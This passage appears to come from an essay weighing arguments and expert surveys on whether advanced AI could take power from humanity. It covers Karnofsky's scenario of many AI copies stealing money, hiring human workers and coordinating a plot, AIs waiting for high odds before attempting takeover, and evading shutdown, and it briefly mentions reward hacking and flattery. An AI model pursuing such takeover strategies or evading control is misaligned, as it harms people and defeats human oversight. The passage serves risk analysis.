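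Many problems therefore still take a lot of computation to solve, but this gives less protection than it seems to. Most hardness results concern exact answers to the worst cases. A dispatcher can use a route that is nearly the shortest, and an attacker needs only one plan that works against the existing defences. Hardness can also hinder defenders, who may want to check a large piece of software for every possible flaw. It helps them most in cryptography, where they can choose a problem that is hard in typical cases.

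A plan to take power is also harder to check than a proposed solution to 3-SAT. A computer can quickly check a setting of the switches, but nobody can work out by calculation alone how a government or a crowd will respond to a plan, so a system has to gather evidence from the world.

### AI as a normal technology

Gathering evidence takes time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes future systems that could run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but he adds that the response time of the physical world might limit them. Suppose a ten-year project consists of seven years of thinking and three years of waiting for experiments. Thinking 100 times faster would shorten it only to about three years and one month. A system could save more time by running experiments in parallel or choosing them better, but somebody would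 have to provide the laboratories.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general view on limits of this sort. They separate capability from power and argue that the word "superintelligence" obscures the difference (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A system might be brilliant at strategy and still have no authority to move money or give orders. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI.

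Narayanan and Kapoor restate their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a long chain of events separates an improvement in AI from its effects on society, and that both benefits and harms arrive when people deploy a system, not when they develop it. That gives individuals, institutions and governments many chances to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI systems improved themselves, because many of the limits on the systems' power lie outside them. In terms of the six premises, they accept that capability may rise a long way but doubt that Reach and Success follow from it.

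The break-ins of 2026 are a problem for this view because they happened during tests, so some harm can evidently occur before anyone decides to deploy a system. External limits also last only while people choose to keep them. A company that lets its agents spend money without approval may move faster than its rivals, who then have a reason to do the same. The gradual loss of control that Sienicki and Sienicki describe would come about through decisions like these.

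The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor present their scenario as the median outcome. Someone could agree with them about the median and still see a 10 per cent chance of losing control. The critique also reports that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, so their main argument is not that people would defeat such a system. To answer them, a pessimist needs a route to takeover that doesn't require superintelligence.

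### A population of human-level systems

Holden Karnofsky, who was then working at Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems with merely human skills could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks these people would be a serious threat, and that as many AI systems with the same aim would be too.

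Amodei expects the machines that trained a model to be able to run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, so developers would not need to build extra computers first. A million copies working day and night at that speed would do as much as roughly 40 to 400 million people working 40 hours a week.

Karnofsky considers the objection that such systems have no bodies. This would limit them, but people already do physical work for employers they have never met, and the Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money and hire such workers. He also considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system can overpower the rest. That depends on whether the defenders can trust their own systems. If every developer uses similar training, the systems might share the same fault. If they have different faults, they may fight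 each other, but that would not necessarily benefit people.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* tentatively objects that Karnofsky's story leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of real events. In the story, hundreds of millions of AI systems do scientific research for one company and then turn on it. A government would presumably take an interest in a workforce of that size, and so would its rivals.

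A large conspiracy is also hard to keep secret. Suppose 100 million copies join a plot, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of giving it away. That would mean about 100 leaks a year on average. A plot of only a thousand copies would leak about once in a thousand years, but a thousand copies would be too few to form a rival civilisation. This calculation assumes that the copies act independently, as human conspirators more or less do. Copies of one model may instead reason so similarly that they all keep the secret, or all turn on humans at the same moment without having discussed it, which would make Karnofsky's argument much stronger.

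### One try or many

People might stop even a system that could defeat humanity if they had learned enough from weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think a safety method gets only one try that matters, whereas Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate stage first, in which people can correct mistakes.

Barnett and colleagues take ordinary engineering as their model. Cars, planes and electricity became much safer as people used successive versions and fixed what went wrong. By their account, language models have already followed this pattern. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them, observing problems and patching them, without any general solution to alignment.

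They also imagine genetic engineers making people more intelligent over many generations. The descendants might eventually be able to defeat all unenhanced humans, but the engineers would have had more than one try, because they could study every generation in between. However, the comparison makes AI development look safer than it is, because each human generation takes about 20 years to grow up and would still have human brains and human childhoods. If AI systems spend five years in the middle range and developers release a new version every six months, developers have time for ten rounds of correction, but if the middle range lasts three months, they may have time for none. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the feared version, in which an AI helps to build far stronger successors before people can understand it.

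Slow growth does not remove the critical test either, because one system will still be the first that could win. But with slow growth, people will already have studied a system almost as strong, which helps if the two behave alike.

Gradual progress may not produce a failed attempt to take power before a system is able to succeed. Suppose five successive systems would have a 1, 5, 20, 50 and 90 per cent chance of winning if they tried to take power. If they all share a disposition to act once the chance exceeds 10 per cent, the third system makes an attempt, and people have an 80 per cent chance of surviving it and learning from it. If they share a disposition to wait for 80 per cent, the first four make no attempt, and the fifth makes one and probably wins. Power grows at the same rate in both cases, so gradual progress helps against systems that wait only if researchers can detect that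 disposition before an attempt.

Barnett and colleagues would therefore have to show that the middle range will last long enough, that dangerous systems will become apparent during it, and that people will then remove the cause and not just the visible symptom. They think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking. This view is a reason to work on those problems, but it is circular as an argument against Yudkowsky and Soares, because the dispute is about whether stronger systems will fail in ways that weaker ones do not.

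Yudkowsky and Soares have just as much to prove. They would have to show either that progress will skip the middle range or that lessons learned there will stop applying once a system can win. They would also have to show that the first system able to defeat unaided humans could defeat humans aided by strong AI systems. The point at which a system can win depends on the defenders as well as the attacker, so defences that improve quickly enough could keep every system from reaching it. But those defences would have to hold against each new system, because nobody could correct even one permanent loss of control.

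## What surveys and forecasts of experts show

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, using almost the same questions each time.

### Russell's argument as a survey question

Some respondents read Russell's statement about unconstrained variables and his short statements of Mismatch and instrumental convergence. They then said how important and hard the problem was, and how valuable it was to work on it now.

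AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received replies from 738 of the about 4,271 authors contacted from two leading conferences, or 17 per cent. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered six conferences and journals, offered $50 for taking part, and received replies from 2,778 researchers, or 15 per cent. Each respondent to the 2023 survey saw only some of the questions, and about 1,300 answered the ones on Russell's argument.

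| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important problems in the field | 58% | 54% |
| Moderately important | 24% | 32% |
| Not important, or not a real problem | 18% | 14% |
| Harder or much harder than other problems in AI | 57% | 57% |
| More or much more valuable to work on today than other problems | 27% | 31% |
| Less or much less valuable to work on today | 40% | 30% |

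*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the two later surveys, reports that respondents in 2016 had rated the problem as less important, less urgent and easier.

Most of these researchers evidently take Russell's argument seriously. But the question combines three claims, so someone who accepts only Mismatch could still call the problem very important. A problem can also be important without threatening anyone's survival, for example when a video service neglects its users' well-being.

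### Estimates of extinction

AI Impacts also asked for the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question.

| Cause named in the question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
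| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. For example, answers of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 per cent have a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Reports that quote only the median or only the mean can make the same survey sound reassuring or alarming.

The second question comes closest to the six-premise argument, but its answers are inconsistent with those to the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median was twice as high. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be chance, since different people answered each question, or that a more specific story might seem more believable. The samples were much larger in 2023, which made chance a poor explanation.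 The 3.2-point gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, based on the spread of answers reported in an earlier version of the journal paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

Other changes of wording had larger effects. The 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included examples of the odds of other rare events. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey with somewhat different wording, found a median probability of 2 per cent for an "extremely bad" outcome, compared with 5 per cent in the AI Impacts surveys.

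The low response rate could also bias the results. If the 85 per cent who did not reply in 2023 would have given estimates half as high on average, the mean for the whole group would fall from 16.2 to 9.3 per cent. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by keeping its invitation vague about the subject, so that worried people would not be especially likely to accept. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to take part, but seniority made little difference to the answers.

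The median matches Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5 per cent, but this is weak support for his reasoning. A respondent who gives 5 per cent may think that alignment is easy, that people would win a contest with AI, or that the technology will never work.

### Who has heard the argument

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated the reasons for such numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of conference papers, and received 111 replies. Respondents said how well they knew several technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

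Few of the experts Field surveyed knew the term "instrumental convergence". His detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. By comparison, 33 per cent had at most heard of the alignment problem. Field's abstract incorrectly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence.

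Someone who has never met an argument has not rejected it, so their low estimate of risk is weak evidence against the argument. If 63 of 100 experts do not know an argument and 30 of the other 37 accept it, a poll will show that only a minority accept it, although most of those who have considered it do.

Counting only the people who know the argument creates the opposite problem, because people who find a subject convincing are more likely to study it. Astrologers, for example, know the vocabulary of astrology better than astronomers do. Similarly, in the AI Impacts surveys, people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5 per cent among those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried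 may have been more likely to think about it.

Field suggests, on thin evidence, that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. He also gave each respondent one of four texts at random, among them Russell's essay and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. None clearly changed people's views, but only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

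Four of Field's statements roughly match premises of the argument. The averages are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Bearing on the premises | Agreed | Academics' average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | For Capability | 27% | 2.40 | 3.57 |
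| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | Against Reach | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | For Extremity | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | Against Success | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |

In Field's study, academics and safety researchers differ little on self-preservation, which is much of what instrumental convergence means, so people can accept the idea without knowing the term. They differ most on whether people could switch off a misbehaving system. That question belongs to Success, one of the two premises that also divided Carlsmith and Soares. However, all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also taken part in the fellowship programme that supported the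 study.

### Four months of debate

A survey records first reactions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022 with 169 participants, tested whether longer discussion would bring people's views closer together. About half the participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The rest were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers rewarded participants both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

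The superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3 per cent, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75 per cent. The group of AI experts was small, and the 95 per cent interval for its median runs from 0.49 to 10 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts, whose question also covered permanent disempowerment.

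The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, organised a follow-up in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly, to find out what explained the gap. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the participants looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI system able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

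The groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. When the question covered the next thousand years, and included very low well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also stresses that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. Part of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The sceptics generally expected slower change and more time to respond to it. It is unclear how much of the disagreement this explains, because the question changed the list of harms as well as the period.

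### How the forecasts turned out

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and both groups underestimated AI progress. They forecast language models' scores on three tests and the year an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

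| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. But the four results come from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one success than to four. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts were less accurate on green technology. They expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 320,000. The actual figure was about 10,000. Experts may expect technology to advance quickly, which helped them with AI and hurt them with carbon capture.

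The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either side's estimate of extinction risk.

AI researchers had also underestimated how fast their own field would progress. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave AI even odds of proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing open problem within 27. About three years after the survey, OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems. Anyone whose low estimate of extinction depended on slow progress now has a reason to raise it, but the mathematical results don't help anyone judge Mismatch or Success.

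### Newer surveys and lower thresholds

The best-known survey result of 2026 sounds much more alarming than earlier ones, but its threshold for catastrophe was fairly low. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. By Carlsmith's comparison, $100 billion is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. An expert could therefore agree with the panel's result and still think extinction impossible.

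The Forecasting Research Institute now periodically surveys a standing panel of experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* introduces the ninth round, which covered catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. That threshold is far higher than the MIT study's, but still well short of Finality.

In an early survey of this panel, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. Its report at first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after readers objected. The expected share of the panel choosing a scenario can differ greatly from the scenario's probability. If every expert were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid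 scenario, they would all put the probability of a majority choosing it at zero.

Estimates depend on who answers as well as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending a Harvard University event on the subject, using nearly the same question as AI Impacts. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 per cent, three times that of the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The audience had chosen to attend, and the researchers had answered more than two years earlier, before much of the recent progress in AI.

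*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models about this risk, and almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause. The models learned from human writing, including the essays and surveys in this debate, so their answers add little independent evidence.

Human experts also share sources, though to a lesser degree. The 2023 mean of 16.2 per cent, based on 1,321 answers, measures the average view of researchers like the respondents to within about 1.2 points. It could still be very wrong about AI if most respondents relied on the same few arguments, and surveying ten times as many people would not correct a shared mistake.

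Expert judgement is most reliable when experts regularly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9 per cent. Forecasts like these can be scored, but no forecaster has a track record of predicting whether humanity would keep control of systems more capable than itself.
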